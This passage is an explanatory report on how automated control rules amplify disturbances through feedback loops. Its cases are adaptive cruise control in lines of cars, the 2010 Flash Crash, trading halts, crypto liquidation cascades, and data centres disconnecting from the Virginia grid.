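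The researchers then lined up seven examples of car A behind a lead car at 50 mph and had the lead car slow to 44. Each car braked harder than the one in front. The last slowed by 25 mph, which took it below its ACC's minimum operating speed, so the system switched off and returned control to the driver. The initial 6 mph drop had grown by a factor of about 1.23 per car. In a simulation with the estimated values, the last car had stayed above the cut-off, so the fitted model, if anything, underestimated the amplification.

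The system's safe default is to hand control back to the driver. That seems a poor choice here, because the driver has not been using the pedals and has to take over during the hardest braking in the line.

The effect may be smaller in other lines of cars, because seven identical cars on their shortest setting are close to a worst case. They all amplify the same slow waves most strongly, which matters more for a fleet of one model, such as a company's robotaxis, than for ordinary traffic, where makes and drivers vary. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) also found a 2015 luxury electric car to be string unstable, but its simulations showed that a moderately long line of these cars could damp some disturbances, as the test predicts for quick ripples.

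Most other groups have also found string instability. Korbmacher and colleagues describe it in tests of five cars in Sweden, with response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds, and of ten cars in Hungary. In another trial, seven cars drove almost 500 km on public roads, and lines of more than three or four became too unstable to be safe when speeds fluctuated. The findings differ mainly on long gaps. An analysis of several experiments in a shared database found that longer settings promoted string stability, whereas all seven of Gunter's models were unstable at both the shortest and longest settings. Both findings could be right if other manufacturers soften the response less when the driver selects a longer gap.

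It is also unclear whether ACC is worse than human drivers. Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial systems might still amplify disturbances less than people do. Korbmacher and colleagues think the systems often do worse because they respond slowly and do not anticipate. Human drivers can see brake lights several cars ahead, but the rule above uses only the car directly in front.

Nobody appears to have published comparable measurements of 2025 or 2026 models. Korbmacher and colleagues stated in April 2025 that current commercial systems are not string stable, but the latest tests they cite are from 2021. The finding very likely still holds for a large share of the cars on the road, since many from the model years tested are still in use, but applying it to new models is an extrapolation. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller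 With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* proposed another design in July 2026.

### What a test of one car can miss

All seven models would probably pass a test in which one car follows a leader and must keep a safe distance and settle after each change of speed. A line of these cars still amplifies braking, because neither requirement limits how far a follower may overshoot.

Two cars are enough to find the fault. Gunter and colleagues identified it from two-car tests, in which car A visibly overshot the lead car's changes of speed. The engineer has to compare how far each car's speed drops, include changes that take half a minute or more, and fail any car whose speed drops further than the leader's.

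Cooperative ACC, in which cars also radio their speed and acceleration to those behind, is one way around the trade-off between stability and capacity. A follower can start braking before its own sensors detect a change. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2014 trial in which four cars were string unstable with ordinary ACC and string stable with the cooperative version, and an earlier trial that cut the time gap to 0.6 seconds. If every vehicle had cooperative ACC, a lane could carry about 4,000 vehicles an hour, according to *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), another review. But a car gains little from a radio if the car in front has none, and Korbmacher and colleagues are uncertain whether the technology will be widely adopted in the near future.

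### One car that absorbs the wave

Human drivers produce the same waves without any automation. In an experiment that Sugiyama and colleagues published in 2008, 22 drivers tried to hold a steady 30 km/h on a single-lane circuit 230 metres round. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, then a wave formed without any junction, roadworks or lane change to trigger it. Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model* (2008) describes the wave travelling backwards round the circuit, forcing some cars almost to stop while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front.

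On a ring road, the first car follows the last, so a disturbance eventually returns to the car that started it. The loop gain is roughly the product of all the cars' gains, so a single car with a gain near zero could bring it below 1, even if every other driver overreacts.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars, one of which could control its own speed. In the first experiment, the controlled car drove at a speed chosen by an observer and used the gap ahead as a buffer, so it did not brake with the car in front unless the gap became too short. When the two cars were moving at the same speed, it kept to the chosen speed if the gap was over 6 metres, slowed progressively below that, and stopped at 4.5 metres. These distances increased when it was catching up. In the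 second experiment, a trained human driver did much the same thing by hand. In the third, a program based its target speed on the car's own average speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap.

| What controlled the speed | Spread of speeds (standard deviation) | Fuel per 100 km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, with an observer's target | 3.31 → 0.64 m/s | 24.6 → 14.1 l | 1,827 → 2,085 |
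| Trained driver | 2.36 → 1.19 m/s | 21.8 → 17.0 l | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| Program, with its own average | 3.85 → 1.74 m/s | 29.0 → 20.9 l | 1,755 → 1,711 |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit because they compare the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control, which in the first experiment lasted only 55 seconds. The other drivers also had instructions to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth out the wave themselves. The sequence of events in the first experiment is better evidence. The wave faded when the controlled car's target speed was 7.5 metres per second, returned at 8, faded again when the observer lowered the target to 7.5, and reappeared when the driver took over.

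The right target speed depends on the other cars, and on an open road it keeps changing. In that sequence, the car was faster than the traffic at 8 metres per second, so it kept using up its buffer and having to brake.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

The CIRCLES consortium, a group of four American universities working with Nissan and Tennessee's transport department, tested the idea on a real motorway. From 14 to 18 November 2022, it ran 100 specially equipped cars in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Temple University (2023), a member of the group, reports that about 300 cameras tracked every vehicle on a four-mile stretch and the test produced 3,800 hours of driving data. The cars used several control programs, some trained by trial and error in simulation, as *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) explains.

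*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) gives detailed results for one of the hundred cars on one morning. The car's program calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. The first kept the car slow enough to stop safely even if the car ahead braked as hard as it could. The second moved the car's speed towards a target, which came either from a central computer with information on traffic further ahead or from the recent average speed of the car ahead. The third was based on predicted braking by the car ahead, so that the car could respond early and gently.

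Over the 1.4 km behind this car, the variance of speeds was 50 per cent lower than in front of it. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres back, and oscillations appeared again at about 600 metres. Hayat and colleagues call this similar to the effect on the ring, over about twice the length. But the reduction was much smaller. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by 29 per cent, compared with 81 per cent in the best ring experiment. Attributing the reduction to the car also requires assuming that the traffic behind would otherwise have behaved like the traffic in front, which is hard to establish from a single run.

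The waves' return at 600 metres is expected on an open road. The controlled car blocks disturbances from ahead, but the drivers behind it create new ones, which never come back round to the controlled car to be absorbed. Keeping a lane smooth would take a controlled car every few hundred metres. If slow traffic has a car every 25 metres, one controlled car every 600 metres is about 4 per cent of the traffic.

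The consortium makes a similar claim. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* states that controlled cars making up about 5 per cent of traffic can smooth the waves and reduce fuel consumption for everyone, but it gives no figure for the saving. Hayat and colleagues had expected a share of only 1 to 3 per cent. The single-car result makes smoothing plausible for the traffic close behind each controlled car, but it does not measure the fuel saved by the whole stream.

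The trial also exposed a weakness in the controlled car's front sensor, which could lose track of the car ahead on a bend or a hill. The program might then greatly overestimate the gap and drive far too fast for the actual distance. Hayat and colleagues report that they encountered this problem several times during the experiment. They had proved mathematically that the program would avoid a collision if the car started at a safe distance and nobody changed lanes dangerously in front of it, but the proof depended on the program having the correct position of the car ahead.

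## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 and trading programs that followed volume

A trading program can respond to the activity of a whole market, including activity it causes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, one such program was selling in a volatile US market when the Dow Jones share index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. The index regained almost all of the loss in the next 15 minutes. No news explained the fall or the recovery, and the event became known as the Flash Crash.

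The program sold E-Mini futures. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date, and the E-Mini is a future on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Market makers offer to buy and to sell throughout the day, earning small price differences without holding much for long. High-frequency traders do something similar with computers that react within thousandths of a second.

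### The selling rule

The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It describes a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share portfolio against further falls. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) names the company as Waddell & Reed. The company's program followed a simple rule, which was to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

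Heavy trading usually means many people are willing to buy, so a seller who takes a small share of the volume should not move the price much. The rule also slows the sale when the market is quiet. According to the CFTC and SEC, the company took more than five hours to complete its previous sale of this size, using both manual trading and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. The sale on 6 May took about twenty minutes.

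### From 2:32 to 3:00

The program started at 2:32 p.m. New York time. Share prices had been falling all day, partly because of bad financial and political news from Europe, and there were fewer buy orders than usual.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but they did not keep what they bought. For *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied confidential records of every E-Mini trade that day and on the three days before, and classed 16 of the roughly 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale before they had to start selling too. They often sold to one another. The CFTC and SEC found that in one 14-second period shortly before the low, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more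 than they sold.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought cheap E-Minis and sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500. Their selling spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the share markets in New York.

The steepest part of the fall began at about 2:42. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-Mini had lost nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

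At that moment the exchange's stop logic paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The stop logic is a runtime monitor that checks for chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. It pauses trading when executing a chain would move the price by more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new price, the market steadied, and the E-Mini was back near its earlier level by about three o'clock.

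Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-Mini had turned. The official report found that many firms' trading programs had paused when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check the data. Some firms then reduced their trading or withdrew. Pausing was a reasonable safe default for each firm, but when many did it at once, sell orders had almost no buy orders to trade against. Some sell orders traded at stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as a penny that market makers posted to meet a duty to quote and never expected to trade at. Aldrich and colleagues relay that Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was at $39.51 a minute later, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000.

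Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 prices. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

### How the sales could raise their own target

The selling rule used volume as a measure of how many contracts the market could absorb. But if traders resell a contract ten times in a minute, they add ten trades to the volume without adding a lasting buyer. The program then sells more, because trading in the contracts it already sold has raised its target.

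Let V(t) be the number of contracts traded in minute t, and V0 the number that would trade each minute without the program. Let m be how often each contract that the program sells changes hands, counting the first sale. If all of that trading happens in the next minute, then:

V(t+1) = V0 + 0.09·m·V(t)

This illustration is not fitted to the day's trading. If the loop gain, 0.09m, is below 1, volume settles at V0 ÷ (1 − 0.09m).

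| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Loop gain | Volume settles at | Program's sales per minute, if V0 is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.1 × V0 | about 990 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.8 × V0 | about 1,640 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 × V0 | 9,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | no limit | no limit |

The threshold is at m = 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11. Below it, the loop can still do a lot of damage. With m = 10, volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 19,000 after one minute, 27,100 after two and about 68,600 after ten. The program's sales rise from 900 contracts a minute to about 6,200, although no additional buyers have decided to hold E-Minis.

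Nobody knows the true value of m that afternoon, and it probably changed from minute to minute. In the simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of a flash crash depends on the number of fast traders who take up other people's orders relative to the number of slower, long-term investors. The value of m might depend on the same ratio, because more fast traders and fewer long-term investors would mean more resales before a contract reached someone who wanted to keep it.

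The program sold its first 35,000 contracts in about 13 and a half minutes, or 2,600 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 in roughly six and a half minutes, or more than 6,000 a minute. The faster selling is weaker evidence for the loop than it may seem, because it came after the low, when many other people were trading heavily for their own reasons.

Leaving the program's own sales out of the volume it counts would raise the threshold for m only from about 11 to about 12, because the resales would still count. A ceiling on contracts per minute would work better, since it holds at any volume. With a ceiling of 1,250, the sale would have taken at least an hour. The company could also have set the program to stop if the price fell by, say, 2 per cent, which would have left the company with unsold contracts but given a person time to look at the market.

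Testing for this problem requires a simulated market in which some of the buyers resell. A replay of old market data would not have revealed it, because recorded volume stays the same however much the program sells. A fixed list of rivals' prices would have hidden the fault in the booksellers' programs in the same way.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, objected to the official account the day after its publication. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the sale made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. The program sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The exchange had an interest in defending its market, but these figures make it harder to blame the program alone.

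The 5 per cent figure is the easier one to explain. Nine per cent of the previous minute's volume is a smaller share of the current minute's when volume is growing. This lag is probably only part of the explanation, because volume would have had to grow 1.8-fold every minute, or almost eightfold over the whole period, to bring the share down to 5 per cent. Another part may be that about half of the seller's orders were limit orders, which trade only at a set price or better and can go unfilled in a falling market.

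Comparing the sales and purchases of investors who meant to keep their new positions gives a better measure of pressure on the price than the share of total volume, because so much of the volume was resale. Kirilenko and colleagues found that between 2:32 and 2:45:28, accounts that were heavy net sellers over the day sold 33,944 more contracts than the heavy net buyers bought. The program's 35,000 sales were slightly larger than this gap. Without them, the two sides would have roughly balanced, provided everyone else had traded in the same way.

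CME's point about the rising price is stronger. If the program's selling was enough to push the price down before the pause, it is unclear why the price rose afterward, while the program sold more than twice as fast. The difference must have come largely from buyers.

One explanation, for which Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) claim only "suggestive evidence" in *The flash crash*, is that arbitrage between markets broke down. Normally, arbitrageurs connect the markets, so a large seller of E-Minis is also selling indirectly to buyers of SPY and of individual shares. When arbitrage stops, the seller has to rely on buyers of E-Minis alone. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices in different markets separated just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices separated first also crashed first. When the gap was widest, sellers were offering E-Minis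 at more than 1 per cent below what buyers were bidding for SPY, although both track the same index. He estimates that the disruption cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or about 2 to 6 per cent of the value of the sale.

This explanation fits the official account better than it may seem to. The rule relied on volume reflecting the whole market's capacity to absorb sales. Resale made volume a worse guide to that capacity, and the loss of arbitrage reduced the capacity. The loss of arbitrage would be an independent cause if a cable fault or slow data feed cut off the arbitrageurs, but part of the program's effect if the heavy selling came first and made them withdraw.

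#### High-frequency traders

The evidence suggests that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, played a secondary part in it. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. For the published version, they tested whether the traders changed their behaviour by comparing the second-by-second relation between prices and the traders' holdings on 6 May with that of the three days before. They found no significant change while the price fell, though the relation did change for the slower market makers.

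On ordinary days, the fast traders tended to buy or sell just before the price moved. They made 34 per cent of the aggressive sales at the best available price overall, but 55 per cent of the last hundred before that price dropped. Trading this way normally costs slower traders a fraction of a cent in the dollar. On 6 May the fast traders traded in much the same way when very few buy orders were left, and shortly before the pause they rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts as the price again fell sharply. Their programs seem to have worked as usual, but in conditions where that was no longer harmless.

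#### The trader in London

In April 2015 the US government charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-Minis from London, with helping to cause the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade. His program placed four to six very large sell orders, each at least three or four price steps above the best offer. When the price moved, the program moved the orders with it, so they stayed visible but almost never traded. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program ran for more than four hours on 6 May. The orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the E-Mini.

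Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders that day. He agreed to pay more than $38 million and received a year of home detention after four months in a London jail (*Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). His admission is good evidence of spoofing but weak evidence about the cause of the crash, because it was part of a settlement and he had no special knowledge of why other people's programs stopped buying.

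Sarao cancelled the orders at 2:40, about two minutes before the steepest fall, which does not support the government's case. Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the full list of orders to the millisecond and found little or no relation between orders so far from the current price and later price changes. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, but concede that nobody can rule out afterwards that some programs were tracking those distant orders.

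FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* raises a different objection, that Sarao did the same thing thousands of times and only one of those days had a Flash Crash. His spoofing was therefore not enough by itself to cause the crash, but it could still have contributed on a day when the market was already short of buyers. The same argument would also clear the high-frequency traders of blame, since they behaved much as usual.

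On balance, the official explanation holds up best, with one addition. A trading program sold a large volume, regardless of price, in a market with few buyers, and fast resale and failing arbitrage made the shortage of buyers worse. Sarao may have contributed a little. After his arrest, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash.

### What the five-second pause did

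The five-second pause appears to have been very successful for such a small intervention, and CME Group credits it with giving traders time to enter the buy orders the market needed. If it helped, it did so by interrupting the chain of stop orders and fast resales, and by letting buyers see a price that was no longer moving. It is very unlikely to have worked by restraining the selling program, because five seconds without trades reduces a one-minute volume count by only a twelfth, and the program sold faster afterwards.

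Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible explanation: firms that had withdrawn because the data made no sense may have returned once the public data feed began to label old trades as late. During the fall, the feed had carried increasingly old SPY trades as if they were new. It began to label them as late when the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause. The researchers call this explanation preliminary, and the pause may itself have allowed the feed to catch up. The two events happened seconds apart in a single crash, so their effects are difficult to separate.

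Regulators nevertheless concluded that individual shares should have pauses too. They also banned stub quotes. From 2013, US exchanges introduced a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is normally 5 per cent either side for large companies and wider for smaller ones. If the best quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

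This would have prevented the one-cent Accenture trade. But the design treats each share separately, and the 2010 crash showed that prices depend on traders who work across many shares at once.

### More than a thousand halts on 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after a steep fall in Chinese shares. Within a few hours, the new rule had halted trading more than a thousand times, in several hundred shares and funds. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. The prices of many of these funds "appeared to come unhinged from their underlying value", according to a description relayed by Encyclopedia.pub. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about a quarter at its low, while the index was down by little more than 5 per cent.

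Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the fund trades below that value, they buy it and sell the shares it contains. They need to know what those shares are worth and be able to trade them, and a trading halt prevents both.

Suppose that halted shares make up 20 per cent of a fund, and an arbitrageur thinks they could reopen anywhere between 5 and 30 per cent down. The value of the whole fund is then uncertain by 0.20 × 25, or 5 per cent. A cautious arbitrageur will not buy until the fund is underpriced by at least that much, and until then its price can keep falling. A 5 per cent drop is also enough to reach the edge of a normal price band, so the uncertainty from halts in the shares can help to trigger a halt in the fund, which makes it harder for investors to hedge other positions with it.

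Some halts delayed the recovery. After a halt, a fund could reopen at a price far below the value of its holdings, and the new band formed around that price. When buyers pushed the price back up towards the value of the holdings, it hit the top of the band and trading stopped again.

Many shares listed in New York also opened late that morning, which left arbitrageurs without prices, as the halts did. Without price bands, there might have been more one-cent trades. A useful test of the halts would stop trading in a few hundred related shares together and measure how far the prices of funds that hold them move from the value of the funds' holdings. Dropping one share's price and checking that trading stopped would not have revealed this problem. Exchanges later changed the reopening rules so that a halted share or fund stays closed everywhere until its home exchange has held an auction, with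 limits on the price at which it can reopen.

### Automatic liquidations on 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges let customers place large bets with small deposits. To protect themselves, they automatically sell a customer's position once the deposit no longer covers the likely loss. Someone who puts down $10,000 to hold $100,000 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10 per cent, so the exchange sells a little before that point. This sale, called a liquidation, pushes the price down and brings the next customer closer to the limit. One automatic response triggers the next in a cascade, which can also happen when equipment disconnects from a power grid.

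A loop of falling prices and forced liquidations runs away when each fall triggers enough sales to cause another fall at least as large. In an invented example, each 1 per cent fall triggers $200 million of liquidations, and it takes $250 million of sales to push the price down by 1 per cent. The loop gain is 200 ÷ 250 = 0.8, so an initial fall of 2 per cent grows to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 10 per cent. If some buyers withdraw and $150 million of sales is enough to move the price by 1 per cent, the gain rises to 1.33, and the fall continues until new buyers arrive or there are no more positions to liquidate. A rule that has been harmless for months can therefore become very destructive within minutes when buyers withdraw.

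On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than 10 per cent within hours, and many smaller coins fell much further. The data firm CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of liquidated positions in 24 hours, the largest total it had recorded, and thought the true figure was probably higher because some exchanges publish only part of their liquidations. Unlike the crash of 2010, this one began with news, so some of the fall came from traders changing their minds about what the coins were worth. The total measures the size of the bets that exchanges closed, not the money that customers lost.

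One part of the episode closely resembles the volume rule. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, accepted deposits of USDe, a token that is supposed to be worth a dollar, and valued them at the token's price in its own market. During the sell-off, that price dropped to about 65 cents while USDe traded close to a dollar elsewhere. Customers who had deposited it appeared to have a third less money behind their bets, which was enough to trigger liquidations, and selling the seized tokens in the same market could lower the price further. Binance later paid affected customers about $283 million and changed the calculation to include what the token's issuer would pay to redeem it, which trading on Binance does not directly move.

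Binance said that the wider market had reached its low before the token's price collapsed. If so, the valuation rule hurt customers who held the token but did not start the crash. The claim is plausible, but Binance has the most to lose if it is wrong.

The exchanges' last safeguard, auto-deleveraging, had a side effect much like that of the 2015 halts. When liquidations cannot cover the losses and an exchange's reserve fund runs short, the exchange closes winning bets on the other side. This keeps the exchange solvent, but a winning bet is sometimes half of a hedge. A trader might own one coin and bet against a similar one, so that a general fall in prices costs nothing. If the exchange closes the winning bet, the trader still owns a coin that is losing value and has a good reason to sell it at once. Market makers, who use such hedges constantly, are also the traders whose buy orders could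 have slowed the fall.

No regulator appears to have published a reconstruction of the day comparable to the official report on the 2010 crash. Producing one would be harder because the trading was spread over many exchanges in different countries, whereas every E-Mini trade in 2010 went through a single exchange that had to give its records to the CFTC. Without account-level records from all the large exchanges, it is difficult to tell how much of the fall came from the liquidations and how much from people who chose to sell.

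## Data centres that left the power grid together after counting voltage dips

On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts (MW), as much as a large power station produces, left the grid in a sequence that instruments timed to the millisecond. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, found in its *Incident Review* that no power-company equipment had disconnected them. The data centres' own controls had moved them to backup power, mostly because a rule for reconnecting a damaged line had set off another rule for counting voltage dips.

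### Reclosing and backup power

When a power line short-circuits, a very large current flows into the fault and the voltage drops across the surrounding area. Automatic breakers at both ends of the line open within a few hundredths of a second, and the voltage recovers everywhere else. Nearby customers stay connected but experience a brief voltage dip.

Most faults on overhead lines are temporary. Lightning, for example, may start an arc that goes out once the current stops. The breakers therefore close again automatically after a set delay, which engineers call reclosing. If the fault is still there, reclosing causes another dip and the breakers open again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, they stay open until a crew has dealt with the line.

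Computers can fail during a very short voltage dip, so data centres power them through an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, which switches to a battery almost instantly. The usual kind returns to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. Its battery only has to last through the dip or, in a longer outage, until a diesel generator starts. Some sites instead use a flywheel joined to a diesel engine, and staff normally have to switch these back to the grid by hand.

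Many of the Virginia data centres also counted voltage dips. According to NERC, the typical threshold is three dips within one minute. At the third dip, the site switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it manually.

### Six dips in 82 seconds

The fault on 10 July was permanent because a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, had failed. The breakers at each end of the line tried to reclose three times. Both ends first tried together, half a second after the fault, and then took turns. This caused six dips, which cut the voltage in the area to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. The last column below gives the count, worked out by hand.

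| Dip | Cause | Seconds after the first dip | Duration | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original fault | 0 | 42 ms | 1 |
| 2 | Both ends reclose | 0.53 | 66 ms | 2 |
| 3 | End A recloses | 15.86 | 58 ms | **3** |
| 4 | End B recloses | 21.28 | 50 ms | 4 |
| 5 | End A recloses | 76.25 | 66 ms | 2 |
| 6 | End B recloses | 81.67 | 59 ms | 2 |

The count reached three just under 16 seconds after the first dip. About 1,260 of the 1,500 MW disconnected at that moment and did not come back for hours. (NERC describes this as the third reclosing attempt in its text and as the second at one end of the line in its table, but ties it to the third dip in both.) Some of the other 240 MW may have been load at sites with flywheels, which disconnect at the first dip and return slowly.

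The count had fallen back to two by the fifth dip, which came 60.39 seconds after the third, just outside the one-minute window. The sixth dip also came 60.39 seconds after the fourth, so the last four dips alone would not have set off the counter.

If dip k happens at time t(k), the counter stays below three only if, for every k:

t(k+2) − t(k) > 60 seconds

In other words, each dip has to come more than a minute after the last but one. Several possible reclosing schedules compare as follows:

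| Reclosing schedule | Dips, in seconds after the fault | Three in a minute? |
|---|---|---|
| As on 10 July | 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76, 82 | Yes, at 16 |
| Without the immediate attempt | 0, 16, 21, 76, 82 | Yes, at 21 |
| Every 20 seconds | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | Yes, at 40 |
| Every 31 seconds | 0, 31, 62, 93, 124, 155 | No |
| Immediate attempt, then pairs a minute apart | 0, 0.5, 61, 66, 122, 127 | No |
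| Immediate attempt only | 0, 0.5 | No |

The schedule with pairs a minute apart looks like the best compromise. It keeps the immediate attempt, which deals with the briefest faults, and lengthens the wait before the next one by only about 45 seconds. But three dips in a minute is just the typical setting. A site that counts dips over 90 seconds would still leave the grid at 61 seconds, so the power company cannot choose a safe schedule without knowing its customers' settings.

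Changing the counter would also have kept the data centres on the grid. The count peaked at four, so it would never have reached a limit of five. A counter that treated dips less than ten seconds apart as one event would not have tripped either, because it would have recorded three events spread over 76 seconds.

### Sensible settings, copied from site to site

The power company had good reason to keep trying the line, since each line out of service leaves the grid less able to cope with the next fault. But the data centres also had reason to leave the grid. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, gave his own views in a POWER Magazine commentary, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. He points out that moving to a battery costs the owner nothing, while losing a rack of computers can be extremely expensive. Three dips in a minute also suggest that the trouble is continuing,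 and a generator can run for much longer than a battery.

The counter made sense as long as the site was too small for its disconnection to affect the grid. According to *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), the load that disconnected in 2024 consisted of about 60 connections at 25 to 30 substations. The largest was 85 MW and the average was about 25 MW. Grid planners routinely prepare for the sudden loss of a power station much larger than any of these, but historically they had not prepared for so many customers disconnecting at once.

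According to Savalia, companies reused the same reference designs from campus to campus as the industry grew, so their sites came to respond to the same disturbance in the same way.

Suppose 60 data centres each draw 25 MW and have a 5 per cent chance of leaving the grid when a nearby line faults. If they leave independently, the average loss is 75 MW, and a loss of even 300 MW is very unlikely. If they all have the same counter and experience the same dips, the average is still 75 MW, but there is a 95 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 5 per cent chance of losing all 1,500 MW. Assessing each site's reliability separately would not reveal this difference.

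Moving to backup power is a safe default for one data centre, as pausing was for each trading firm in 2010. Its effect on the grid depends on how many other data centres have the same default and trigger.

A site test with a single dip would not have revealed the problem, because the UPS would have switched to its battery and back as intended. The site's engineers would have had to replay the local line's whole reclosing sequence, which they could do only if the power company had told them the sequence. Savalia asks power companies to publish these sequences and wants data centres to stop using counters that keep a campus off the grid for hours. Even a test with the right sequence would show only that one site leaves the grid. To find how much load would leave together, someone with the settings of every site in the area would still have to add up the megawatts.

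### The larger loss of July 2026

NERC published its review in January 2025 and recommended that power companies consider this kind of loss when they set up reclosing. Another sudden loss of about 1,500 MW followed in the same area on 17 February 2025. On the morning of 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of demand disconnected after a single line fault. This was the largest such event recorded by PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States.

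*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes a preliminary timeline from Dominion, the local power company. A conductor pulled loose from its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. The breakers opened at 07:56:09 and reclosed at once, with further attempts 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the fault. These intervals match the 2024 schedule to within about a second.

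A counter that trips after three voltage dips in a minute would have tripped at 07:56:25. Dominion recorded the first loss, of 2,970 MW, eight seconds later. The timing is consistent with a counter, and the delay could reflect how often the control room's measurements update. But neither company has named the counter as the cause, and PJM says only that the sites' response to abnormal voltage was the likely reason.

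The first loss then started a feedback loop that did not matter much in 2024. Heavily loaded power lines lower the voltage, and lightly loaded ones raise it. Power companies also connect capacitor banks to support the voltage when demand is high. When thousands of megawatts of demand disappear, the lines are suddenly lightly loaded and the capacitors are still connected, so the voltage rises. UPS controls respond to high voltage as well as low. According to PJM, the high voltage that followed the first loss made a further 1,099 MW of data centres leave the grid.

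The two losses add up to more than PJM's total, perhaps because some sites reconnected between them or because the measurements differ. PJM's chart also shows its load already down by 3,779 MW at 07:56:45, whereas Dominion puts the second loss almost a minute later, at 07:57:40. By Dominion's timing, the last two reclosing attempts came only 15 and 10 seconds before that loss, so new dips may have caused some of the sites that PJM thinks left because of high voltage to disconnect.

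If high voltage did cause the whole second loss, the loop gain was about 1,099 ÷ 2,970, or 0.37, so the cascade died out. The gain stayed low partly because nearby generators automatically pulled the voltage down, some capacitor banks disconnected themselves, and operators switched in reactors, which lower the voltage. The grid's frequency, which rises when generation exceeds demand, peaked at 60.092 hertz instead of the normal 60, and PJM restored the balance within nine minutes. The data centres were back on the grid within half an hour.

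Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that data centres are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. Savalia thinks the 2024 disconnections were caused by two protection schemes that nobody had coordinated, rather than by sensitivity. He seems to be right about 2024, since most of the load that disconnected and stayed off had remained connected through two deep dips and dropped off only at the third. The published evidence doesn't establish which explanation is right for 2026, but Bernabeu's fits the second wave better if high voltage caused it.

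### Spain and Portugal, where the loop did not die out

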